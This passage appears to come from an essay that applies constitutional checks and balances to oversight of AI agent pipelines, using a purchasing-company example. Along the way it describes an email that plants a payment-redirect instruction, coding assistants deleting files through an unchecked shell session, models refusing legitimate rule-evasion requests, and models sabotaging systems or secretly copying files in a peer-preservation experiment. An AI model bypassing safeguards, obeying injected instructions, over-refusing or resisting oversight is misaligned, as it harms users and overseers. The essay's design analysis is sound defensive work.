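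| Joint consent | Every route to a large payment needs the judge's approval | Carries over |
| Harder rule changes | Loosening a rule takes several people and a waiting period | Carries over with changes |
| Expiry rules | Permissions lapse unless someone renews them | Carries over |
| Independent information and budget | The judge reads company records directly, and someone pays for the time this takes | Carries over with changes |
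| Rival parties | Models from different developers | Does not carry over |
| An outside public | Auditors, customers or regulators who can see a change and act on it | Does not carry over unless someone builds it |

### Choosing and keeping the judge

Colombia's Constitutional Court could stop Álvaro Uribe partly because he had little say over its members. Melton and Ginsburg found that rules on selecting and removing judges work together. In a pipeline, selection and removal are almost the same power. If the finance department cannot choose the judge but can edit its instructions, it has in effect chosen it. Separate appointment therefore has to cover the judge's model, instructions, memory and the settings of the software around it.

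The developer of a hosted model also acts as an appointer, one that courts lack, because it can update the model without asking the company that uses it. The company should keep the same version for as long as the developer allows and repeat its entrance tests after any update. Nobody seems to have compared independently chosen judges with judges chosen by the planner's own department. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's AI shop, where the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

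James Madison expected permanent tenure to free judges from having to please whoever appointed them. A model has no career, so tenure for an agent means only protection against replacement. Making that protection permanent would be a mistake, since a faulty AI judge can make thousands of bad decisions quickly. Long terms can also protect the wrong people, as they did with Orbán's appointees in Hungary.

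A better rule would let either the finance department or an independent audit department suspend the judge immediately, but require both to install a new one. Large orders would wait in the meantime, because if they went through unreviewed, suspending the judge would be the quickest way to avoid review.

### What reaches the judge

Hungary's parliament and the purchasing company both narrowed what their judges could review. Software can't prevent such changes, but it can apply a fixed rule about which cases go to a judge, without discretion. Hungarian court presidents could use administrative exceptions to move a case to another judge. A program that sends every order above a certain total to the judge makes no exceptions unless someone adds them to the code.

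*Trident* also restricts what each model may read. In its example, an agent must pay a caterer whose email contains a planted instruction to send the money to a different account. One model reads the email and answers narrow questions about it, but has no tools or memory. Another writes the rules for the task, such as allowing one capped payment to an account already on file. It sees the user's request, the standing rules and the list of available tools, but never the planner's proposals or the record of denied requests. The planner therefore cannot get the rules loosened by repeating its requests, though the user can still ask for an amendment.

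The purchasing judge has to see the order, but it could receive only the figures, without the planner's arguments, and look up stock levels and prices itself. This would give it information independent of the planner with little extra work.

The monitor also needs a budget, as Bolton and Thrower found legislatures do. Each review costs money and takes time, which is one reason AgentRunner, the commercial pipeline, skips its Critic on more than half of its tasks. Paying people to read the monitor's reports costs far more. If the finance department controls how many auditors the company employs, it can cut their number until the reports go unread, without changing any settings.

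Joint consent is an effective safeguard only if it covers every way to reach the same outcome. Chen and colleagues found that Codex left one way unchecked. Its command rules rejected a forced deletion or required a review, but the assistant could open an ordinary command session, which the rules allowed, and enter the same deletion there without another check. It could therefore delete files in the user's working folder without review, though the sandbox still blocked deletions outside that folder. OpenCode had a similar gap but no sandbox, so its assistant could also delete a file outside the folder without review.

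These cases suggest putting the requirement as close as possible to the thing it protects. The purchasing company's bank, for example, could refuse any large payment that lacks a code from the judge. A new agent or a forgotten script would then face the same requirement as the executor. The company would still have to look for other ways money can leave, such as company cards and refunds.

### Changing the rules

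A demanding procedure gives little protection if one group can satisfy it alone, as Fidesz could in Hungary. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez called a special assembly to write a new constitution and designed the rules for electing it. According to *Autocratic Legalism*, those rules gave his party 95% of the seats for 60% of the vote. When a company requires two signatures, whether both signers answer to the same manager therefore matters more than the number of signatures.

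A waiting period helps only if somebody can use it, as Israeli protesters did while the judicial bills were still before parliament. A company running an agent pipeline can also use the time to test a rule change on past data, which a parliament cannot do with a constitutional amendment. Before a higher approval limit takes effect, the company can rerun last year's orders under the new rule and list every payment that would have escaped review. The replay would miss orders that a planner would place only because the rule had changed, so more payments could escape review than the list shows.

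Rules that are hard to change can also preserve early mistakes. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is much too early for Anthropic to make the document guiding its Claude models difficult to amend. New pipelines have the same problem. Goujon's proposal to let one person tighten a rule but require two to loosen it makes lax rules easier to correct, but some early rules will be too strict. A company could make rules easier to change during a trial limited to small payments, as long as it sets the end date beforehand.

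The political evidence for expiry rules is thin. Chávez's powers to rule by decree had end dates, and the legislature granted him new ones. But expiry should work better in software, because a permission can lapse without anyone confronting its holder. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, gives each thread of work its own short-lived credential, and Jing's approvals expire on first use. The same mechanism could end a supplier's exemption after 90 days. However, an engineer tired of filling in the form could defeat the rule with a script that renews every permission each quarter.

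### Rivals and outsiders

Orbán first governed from 1998 to 2002, in a coalition. *Autocratic Legalism* notes that his partners did not support his more radical plans. In 2010 he no longer needed them. Coalition partners have voters and ambitions of their own, so they can lose when the largest party gains. Models from different developers aren't rivals in this way, because neither loses anything when the other's decision prevails. Mixing model families also did little to reduce false agreement in the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues. A second developer's model can still be worth using if it is good at finding the first one's errors, but using it doesn't create an opposition.

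An agent that works for somebody with opposing interests would be closer to a rival party. *AgentCity* assumes that agents belong to different owners, while the earlier systems it reviews keep every agent under one organisation. The purchasing company could introduce some opposing interest through an insurer that covers fraudulent orders and runs its own judge. The insurer would lose money when it approved a bad order, and the finance department could not rewrite the judge's instructions. But the insurer would probably refuse too many orders, because it would not pay for machines left idle by a refusal.

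Israeli protesters and Hungarian voters helped to protect or replace institutions in which they had no formal role, but a pipeline has no such public. *Autocratic Legalism* argues that even a public misses changes to appointments and jurisdiction, because the changes are technical and people are watching for tanks in the streets. Changes to an agent's settings are at least as technical, and outsiders usually cannot see them. Other agents are a doubtful substitute for a public, since the victims of the cheating enforcer in the simulated town never tried to expel its agents.

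The company can hire an outside auditor to act as a check on the pipeline, much as the public does on a government. The contract could give the auditor the original settings, a live copy of the logs and the right to halt payments. Without the right to halt payments, the auditor would be like the Venice Commission, which could criticise Hungary's government but not stop it.

### When the operator is the problem

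All nine safeguards assume that someone outside the finance department holds some power. If the department can rewrite every role, it resembles a majority that can amend the constitution alone. Jing named the prototype after the Three Departments of imperial China, which respectively drafted, reviewed and carried out policy. They illustrate the problem because all three served the same emperor, though Jing means the name only as organisational inspiration.

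The company can divide the operator's power by giving some settings to an audit department that reports to the board instead of to finance. It can also put part of the system out of its own reach, for example by asking the bank to require a board resolution before changing the payment rules. It can send a fingerprint of every setting to the outside auditor, so nobody can change one secretly.

None of this removes the last decision-maker. The chief executive may be able to dismiss the head of audit, move to another bank and end the auditor's contract. But the company can raise the number of people who must cooperate. By the counting method of Chen and colleagues, raising the approval limit originally took one participant, the finance department. It would take two if audit also had to sign, and three if the bank also waited for the board. Three participants would still be a weak check if they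 were all eager to please the chief executive.

The comparison with a constitutional majority is too pessimistic in one respect, because a company operates under laws it cannot amend. A finance director who captures the judge to pay a friend's business is still committing fraud, and prosecutors don't need the company's permission to investigate. This protection weakens as the operator becomes more powerful. A government that runs its own agents has some control over the law and the prosecutors, and outsiders may find it hard to confront an AI developer whose models much of the economy depends on.

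Some operators don't need to be restrained. A sole owner who spends their own money on pumps, for example, can reasonably change every rule in an afternoon. The case for limiting an operator depends on whether other people, such as shareholders, customers or citizens, bear the consequences.

A model's developer has more basic control over it than the company that deploys it. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude ranks the developer's instructions first, the deploying company's second and the user's third. An essay in Lawfare objects that a constitution normally limits a ruler to protect the ruled, and that this document does not set out to do so. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises the document's seriousness but argues that publishing rules does not make those who write them accountable to the people affected.

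Abiri suggests public drafting as an alternative, which Anthropic has already tried. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public version showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment. Public drafting would involve more people in writing the rules, but it would not check the developer's power unless an outside body could require the developer to adopt them.

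### Agents that refuse orders

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, as Israeli reservists threatened to do in 2023. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey. They recommend rules that forbid AI systems from assisting with coups.

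Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies on the same argument, that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people. Abiri quotes its comparison of Claude with a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. The constitution tells Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

Soldiers' refusal can stop a coup partly because each soldier decides separately, which copies of one model may not do. As an invented example, suppose a coup needs twenty officers and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all twenty obey only about 12% of the time. If they are replaced by twenty copies of a model that always decide alike, all twenty obey 90% of the time. The model would have to refuse about 88% of the time to match the human officers. Using several different models would help, but only to the extent that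 their decisions differ.

Refusal also works better against an open breach, such as an order to shoot, than against gradual consolidation. The purchasing executor sees an ordinary payment for pumps, and the change that made the payment possible may be months old. An operator can avoid giving an order that sounds wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people asked for more cheating when they could get a machine to cheat without giving it exact instructions. A finance director could tell the planner to keep relations with a favoured supplier smooth and let it decide how.

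Current models may even refuse to help people who have good reason to evade a rule. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested 18 model configurations from seven families on requests for help in evading rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the 14,650 requests. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason the rule should not apply but still declined to help. The study did not ask models to enforce such rules, which they might have resisted more. Still, it suggests that models trained to be cautious tend to side with whoever wrote the rules, which in a pipeline is the operator.

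Models also need to refuse consistently, because a model that refused one group but helped another with the same request would shift power toward the group it helped. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much models help users who want to shift power, and whether that help varies with the user's nationality, the language of the request, or whether the user is a person or an AI agent.

This is part of a broader objection that agents able to refuse their operator hold power over the operator. A widely used model could block the same action in thousands of organisations at once, including legitimate action by an elected government. Somebody also has to decide what counts as illegitimate, and at present that is mostly the developer. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the expected behaviour "extremely unclear" when the people directing the model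 are illegitimate. An agent that wrongly concluded the people directing it were illegitimate might think it was entitled to do much more than refuse.

A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it is to assign this power. The US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to Abiri, these limits came only from the contract, because Anthropic's constitution does not fully cover its models for specialised uses. The department responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. By several accounts, the military still used Claude in its strikes on Iran in March, because the model was too deeply built into classified systems to remove quickly. Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting, but argues that such questions should not depend on the moral fortitude of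 one chief executive.

The objection is a good reason to limit refusal but not to abolish it. An agent that openly declines a task, records its reason and leaves everything else alone can delay the operator but cannot take over the operator's role. An agent that sabotages a system or secretly copies files, as some models did in the peer-preservation experiment, takes power that nobody gave it. In an ordinary pipeline, two people from different departments should also be able to carry out the refused task by hand. The operator then needs human cooperation again, which the check was meant to preserve.

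### The purchasing pipeline rebuilt

The purchasing company can use most of these safeguards without new technology. In the rebuilt pipeline, the audit department chooses the judge and reports to the board. The $5,000 limit applies to the company's total purchases from each supplier over the past 30 days, so two $4,200 orders from the same supplier in that period reach the judge. A separate monthly cap covers all unreviewed spending, because the planner could otherwise spread a purchase across several suppliers. The bank enforces both limits. The judge itself looks up stock and prices, and the monitor sends its list to the finance manager and the audit department.

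Any change that loosens a rule needs signatures from finance and audit, ten working days' notice and a replay of last year's orders. It lapses after 90 days unless both departments renew it. The outside auditor keeps the original settings and measures five purchasing outcomes again after each change. If the average number of participants required has fallen below 2.5, from an original 2.8, the change also needs the board's approval.

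The finance department now asks for the same four changes, for the same reasons.

| Request | Result in the first pipeline | Plausible result in the rebuilt one |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit to $10,000 | Permanent | Both departments agree, and the limit returns to $5,000 after 90 days |
| Exempt the reliable supplier | The judge never sees its orders again | Audit refuses, but the judge reviews this supplier's orders first |
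| Share the planner's notes with the judge | The planner supplies the judge's facts | The judge can read the notes but still takes stock and prices from company records |
| Send the monitor's list to the planner | The planner decides what the finance manager hears | The planner gets a copy and fixes small errors, while the full list still goes to finance and audit |

In the first pipeline, the average number of participants fell from 2.8 to 2.2 and stayed there. In the rebuilt one, it falls to 2.6 while the higher limit is in force and then returns to 2.8. The rebuilt pipeline keeps most of the convenience, because the planner still fixes wrong cost codes and the judge still gets background information.

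This result depends on the audit department refusing the exemption. Suppose it agrees instead because the supplier's record really is spotless. The average would then fall to 2.4. The exemption alone lowers it by only 0.2, but the auditor counts the total fall since the first measurement, which is 0.4, so the request would go to the board. If the board agrees too, the exemption still ends after 90 days, although all three could keep renewing it.

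The safeguards would be less effective against a chief executive who controls both departments and the board. They would at least leave a record outside the company, and the bank would need new instructions before releasing unreviewed payments.

The rebuilt pipeline is slower. In an example with invented volumes, the company places 2,000 orders a year. The first judge reviewed 300 of them, and the 30-day totals add another 300 to its reviews. The extra reviews would cost about $66 a year at $0.22 per decision, the average for Jing's language-model judges. The delays matter more than this cost. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound orders, at the low end of the rate for AgentRunner's Critic, about 30 orders a year would wait for a person to correct the mistake, up from 15. At the 11.1% refusal rate of Jing's prototype, about 67 would wait. Both rates come from other kinds of work, so the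 company would have to measure its own.

Pipelines that make decisions all day face a further delay as their logs grow. Looking up past decisions in Jing's log took up to 676 milliseconds once it held 50,000 entries, and a system making a few hundred decisions a day could reach that size within a month or two. Better indexing would reduce the delay. Deleting old entries would too, but an auditor needs them to add up small changes.

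Rule changes also take longer. A higher limit that once took effect the same day now takes two weeks, and both departments have to reconsider it four times a year. If a broken machine stops production, the company can't wait that long, so it needs an emergency procedure. The finance manager and an auditor on call could together release one payment, with an approval that expires once used. The company would have to count these releases, because if people use the emergency procedure every week, it has become the normal one.

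The delays will also produce new requests to loosen the rules. The finance department will hear about every sound order that the judge holds up, but it will have no record of the frauds that the judge deters. A year of figures could therefore show only delays, even if the judge was working well. Planting a few bad orders each month would give the audit department evidence of what the judge catches to weigh against the complaints, as long as finance does not know which orders are planted.
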